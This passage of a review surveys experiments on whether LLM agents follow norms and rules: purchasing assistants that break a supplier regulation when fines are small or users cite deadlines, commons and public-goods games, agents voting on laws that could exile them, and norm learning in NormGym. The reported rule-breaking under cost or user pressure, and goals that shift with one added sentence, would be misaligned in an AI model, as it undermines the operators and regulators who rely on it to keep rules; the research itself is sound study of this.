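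A small fine can reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told twelve models to act as purchasing assistants and keep costs down. A state regulation covers purchases above $1,000 and favours suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charges $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saves $2,400. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the information about fines, and ran each request 25 times. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent across the models. The table shows four of them.

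| Model | Rule as a command, no fine | Rule as a command, small fine | Rule as a neutral statement, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the command came without a fine. It complied about a third of the time with the small fine ($2,400, with an "unlikely" audit), and always with a fine of $7,200 and a "likely" audit. An agent that only compared costs would break the rule both with no fine and with the small one. If a fine simply reduced the payoff from a violation, adding one could never lower compliance.

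Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres in which parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. But the assistant could also infer from the small-fine message that enforcement was weak, and that alone may have reduced compliance. Five of the twelve models still complied every time when the fine was small. With 25 trials per case, only large drops such as Gemini's are clear evidence.

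Pressure from a user had a stronger effect. When the rule was a neutral statement with a small fine, a user's mention of an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9 per cent or less in every model. Telling Grok that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8 to 92 per cent. Each agent acted alone, so the experiment does not show how agents would respond to one another's compliance.

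### Norms that agents make themselves

CRSEC (Ren and colleagues, 2024), an early step towards agents that form their own norms, is an architecture with separate modules for creating, spreading, evaluating and complying with norms. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (AAMAS 2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues use a simpler setting to find out which mechanisms matter. Agents share a fishery and are not told how their actions determine their payoffs. In each round they decide how much effort to put into fishing, may give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent, see how some of the others are doing, and propose and vote on a common norm. A run ends when the fish run out, an agent starves or 50 rounds have passed.

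Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs per condition. They varied whether the agents started with selfish, altruistic or mixed beliefs, and whether the fish regrew slowly or quickly. With fast regrowth, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to 50 rounds, significantly longer than every other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o levelled off at about 30 rounds whatever their starting beliefs, because they settled on cautious norms and kept them. Some groups of smaller models starved when they started out altruistic, because they caught too little. With slow regrowth, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were the only two models that differed significantly from each other.

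To see what sustained cooperation, Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the system in three of the models. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from others lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 in the comparison runs. Groups that could vote but not learn from others lasted 27.1 rounds, and 38.2 if they started out selfish. Selfish agents that could see which others did well may have copied those that overfished. Gupta and colleagues did not remove punishment from these groups, so the comparison does not show whether punishment helped. They removed it only in a separate simulation of agents that follow fixed rules, where cooperation collapsed faster without it.

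Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, look at punishment more closely. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, each agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which grows by 60 per cent before the members share it equally. Each agent also chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a member can spend one token either to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one.

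Agents running on Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment, while agents running on o1-mini contributed 5.4. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Agents running on three of the four models without special training in reasoning punished less than a tenth as often as they rewarded, so they sustained cooperation almost entirely through rewards.

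The five reasoning models all contributed less than the four ordinary models. But o3-mini's contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as its reasoning budget increased, so reasoning may not be the cause of the lower contributions. At the highest setting, its agents earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

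In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a similar game with older Qwen 2.5 models. People's contributions fall over the rounds, but the agents' contributions stayed level or rose. The agents cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, yet they kept contributing in a round they knew was the last. A player that calculated its payoffs would stop contributing then, so such agents may not respond to repetition as game theory predicts.

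### Agents that vote on binding laws

In these games, agents can ignore the norms they adopt. By contrast, in Rehm's (2026) *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents in a fishery write laws as short programs, which the system carries out automatically if a majority approves them. This is regimentation, so the agents' real decision is how to vote. A law can limit catches, move money between agents or exile an agent.

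Rehm ran eight models five times each, with and without laws. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent with laws, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the share was 0 per cent without laws and 2.5 per cent with them. Agents often proposed to exile someone but approved only 1.6 per cent of the proposals whose preview named the victim.

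To find out why, Rehm had agents vote on several versions of a law from one of the runs. They approved it 8 per cent of the time if the preview named an agent who would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent of the time if the removal would happen only in a later crisis. In another test, Rehm kept the law and the state of the fishery the same but varied a short note added to the instructions. Agents approved their own removal between 2.5 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on the note.

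No fixed goal hierarchy can explain that range, because the law and the system stayed the same, and therefore so did each agent's utility. One could treat the added sentence as part of the agent's goals, but then anyone who can write to the agent can change its goals.

### Learning a norm from sanctions

The formal compliance game also assumes that agents know the norm. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a newcomer can work it out. The newcomer spends 200 steps moving around a simulated place, such as a café, alongside scripted agents. Everyone is subject to a hidden norm, such as a ban on using a certain door, and a red cross appears on any agent that breaks it. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model cannot guess them from its knowledge of human customs. The newcomer must then complete new tasks without any violations.

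Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 per cent of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 per cent. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7 per cent, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it. The best human result for each norm averaged 88 per cent, but this figure leaves out the less successful participants.

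The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from those of others and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unsanctioned moves that broke this supposed rule, but gave up the belief only after it was sanctioned itself. A designer who relies on visible sanctions to teach newcomers a norm may therefore have to accept that each of them will break it before learning it.

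### How the formal assumptions fare

The table compares the main experiments with four assumptions of the compliance game.

| Experiment | Are goals stable? | Does the designer know the agents' ranking? | Is compliance a one-off decision? | Is detection reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Steinhardt | Instructions are fixed, but fine-tuning changes behaviour | No | No, agents act every round | No, it depends on reports and a fallible check |
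| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Firms always seek profit | Only for profit, not for obedience | No, firms decide every round | Partly, a program looks for signs of collusion |
| Okamoto and colleagues | No, wording and pressure change choices | No | Mostly, each trial is one purchase | No, audits are random |
| Gupta and colleagues | No, agents revise their beliefs | No | No, agents decide every round | No, agents judge one another |
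| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Not tested | Only the payoffs | No, agents decide every round | Yes, contributions are visible |
| Rehm | No, one sentence changes votes | No | There is no such decision, since laws run automatically | Not needed |
| Li and colleagues | The task is fixed | Only the rewards | No, agents act at every step | Yes, sanctions are immediate and public |

In all these experiments, researchers can specify payoffs in tokens or profit, but they don't know how the agents rank goals such as obedience, a user's wishes and the welfare of others. A designer can therefore only measure how often agents comply under particular conditions.

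Compliance rates don't show why agents comply. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, point out that a high rate may mean that agents accept a norm or only that they fear sanctions. The difference matters once monitoring weakens. Their position paper, which reports no experiments, is about systems in which software agents act for people and organisations. They argue that people's priorities change and that some people discover theirs only when they have to act, so even an accurate ranking may soon be out of date. They propose continuously measuring how well norms fit values and revising the norms when the gap grows.

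### What the simulations cannot show about deployed agents

None of these experiments can show how often deployed agents will break norms, because the researchers designed the situations to produce conflict. Ye and Steinhardt made half of all agents bad, Okamoto and colleagues made every certified supplier much more expensive, and Li and colleagues chose tasks in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. The resulting violation rates are still useful for comparing models or mechanisms under the same conditions. The simulations also can't show whether a mechanism would keep working over months against people who keep looking for weaknesses, or after a company replaces the underlying model.

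In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) analysed 39,026 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Posts with instructions drew a larger share of warnings and objections than other posts. However, Manik and Wang used keywords to identify both the instructions and the warnings and objections, so a post could count as containing instructions just because it contained a word such as "use" or "run". They also could not tell whether any agent followed the instructions or heeded the warnings.

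*MoltNet* (2026), which covers about 148,000 agents on the same network, also reports that agents object when others break a community's norms. The agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and moved away from the character described in their profiles, which is further evidence against stable goals.

It is often unclear whether such data reflect the behaviour of the agents or of the people prompting them. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), the posts that attracted the most public attention, such as claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, came overwhelmingly from agents that showed strong signs of direct human prompting. Some of the apparent norm enforcement on Moltbook may also come from people telling their agents what to write.
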